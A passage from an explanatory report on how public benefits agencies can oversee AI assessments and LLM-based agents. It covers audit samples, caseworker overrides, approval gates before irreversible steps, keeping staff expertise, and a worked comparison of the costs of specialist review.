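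The agency should also state whether staff can replace a result entirely or only adjust it within a margin. Australia's aged care assessors could do neither. But caseworkers should not have to keep correcting the same fault. If a system regularly gives people with cerebral palsy too few hours of care, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban want managers to fix the system, with help from technical experts who do not work for the vendor.

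Managers should also investigate when staff suddenly override fewer results. The system may have improved, or staff may have stopped checking. An audit sample can show which happened, because the error rate should fall only if the system has improved.

Applicants can check some things better than anyone in the agency. For example, when a system matches records from several databases, the applicant can tell at once if one of them belongs to someone else. Before making a decision, an agency could use this knowledge by showing applicants the facts it plans to rely on.

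The most contentious proposal is that agencies consider presuming in the applicant's favour when they cannot oversee the system quickly enough to avoid delays. This would keep families from going without food while they wait for a specialist. But any resulting overpayments would count as errors under SNAP, so a state close to the 6% threshold would have a strong financial reason to refuse.

### AI agents

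Checks are harder to divide when the system takes actions as well as giving answers. AI agents, usually built on LLMs, carry out a series of steps and use other software along the way. An agent might read an application, request a wage record, calculate the benefit and send the notice. If each of ten steps had an independent 98% chance of being right, all ten would be right in about 82% of cases. A caseworker who saw only the notice might not know which step to check.

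Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, interviewed six German officials about how their agencies oversee digital projects. Separate units for data protection, security and accessibility approve a project when something changes, such as a new feature or a new kind of data, but generally do not monitor it afterwards. Some project teams had reduced their plans to avoid trouble with these units.

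An agent can take many actions between two such approvals. Schmitz and colleagues conclude that the departments using an agent must do much of the continuous oversight, with some central coordination. But they note that staff in these departments often have heavy workloads and few digital skills. They therefore recommend separate tools for technical teams and subject experts, with screens that use the language of each person's work.

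If an AI agent handles benefits, a caseworker might see "rent taken from the 2024 lease" and recognise that the family has moved, while a technical team monitors failed database queries. The agency could also make the agent wait for approval before any step that is hard to undo, such as stopping a payment. Six interviews in one country, with people the researchers recruited through a course on AI, cannot show that this arrangement works, but they suggest that an approval process designed for ordinary software would leave long periods without oversight.

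### Keeping the expertise

All of this depends on having specialists. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, use principal-agent theory, which concerns people who delegate a task to someone they cannot fully supervise. They identify three risks in delegating government work to AI:

- **Assessability:** officials may be unable to understand how the system reached a decision.
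- **Dependency:** the agency may lose the expertise it would need to take the work back.
- **Contestability:** people may have no effective way to challenge a decision.

They argue that when AI works well at first, it can lead an agency to use it more and keep fewer people who could do the work. By the time problems appear, the agency cannot easily go back.

Wuttke and colleagues tested how 1,198 people in the UK reacted to descriptions of AI in tax, welfare and bail decisions. A description of the benefits alone modestly raised trust in government, but people also felt less in control. When the description added that the state could become dependent on AI, trust fell below its level for human decisions, and the share of people who felt a loss of control rose from 45% to 82%. The other two risks had similar effects. The study is good evidence about public attitudes, but it didn't test whether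 agencies lose expertise or how quickly.

Caddy may affect how well future supervisors know the rules. Today's trainees are likely to become those supervisors, and trainees used to learn partly by asking supervisors questions. If they only pass on approved answers, they may learn less. They may also learn more, because they see many good answers with links to the sources. The Caddy team can tell which subjects advisers know poorly from the questions they ask, and it plans to use this for training.

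An agency could have staff decide a random share of cases without AI. This would keep them in practice and show how accurate they are unaided, which the agency needs to know to judge whether the system still helps. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban also recommend that agencies be able to return quickly to a fully human process, which is possible only if enough staff still know how to do the work.

### Does specialist review use up the savings?

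An agency that buys AI to save time may object that specialists will spend that time checking its assessments. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban themselves expect the cost of oversight to offset the efficiency gains agencies hope for.

This is not always so, even when people check everything. i.AI's *Insights* summarises an evaluation of Extract, a tool that turns planning documents into digital records. Extract was not good enough to run without review, but i.AI estimated that councils could create records in about half the time, including corrections. In another evaluation, reviewers took 19 seconds per response to check the themes an AI tool had assigned in a consultation on disability benefits. But a consultation response takes far less time to read than most case files, and in a different consultation, staff still had to read every response to write the full report.

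How an agency should divide the checking of casework depends on how many cases the specialists see. Suppose AI saves 10 minutes on each of 10,000 assessments a month, or about 1,667 hours, and 5% of the assessments are wrong. A specialist takes seven and a half minutes per case and corrects 80% of the errors they see. Under targeted review, specialists see 1,500 cases, which contain half the errors. In every row of the table, auditors also spend an hour on each of 300 random cases.

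| | Hours spent on checks | Hours still saved | Wrong assessments left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit sample only | 300 | 1,367 | About 500 |
| Targeted review and audit sample | 488 | 1,179 | About 300 |
| Review of every case and audit sample | 1,550 | 117 | About 100 |

The objection is right about the last row, where checking uses up nearly all the savings. Targeted review keeps about 70% of the savings but leaves 200 more assessments wrong. Correcting those 200 would take about 1,060 more hours of specialist time, or a little over five hours per error.

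The audit sample can reduce errors in later months. Under targeted review, it would contain about nine errors. If four of them were missed medical deductions, the agency could correct the program or send every similar case to a specialist. People who had already received a wrong decision would benefit only if the agency also searched past cases for the same mistake.

An agency could have specialists review every decision that would end or sharply reduce essential support, and rely on targeted review and sampling for the rest. Five hours of specialist time is a lot for a $60 mistake in one month's benefit, but it is worthwhile if it keeps someone with cerebral palsy from losing 24 hours of help a week.
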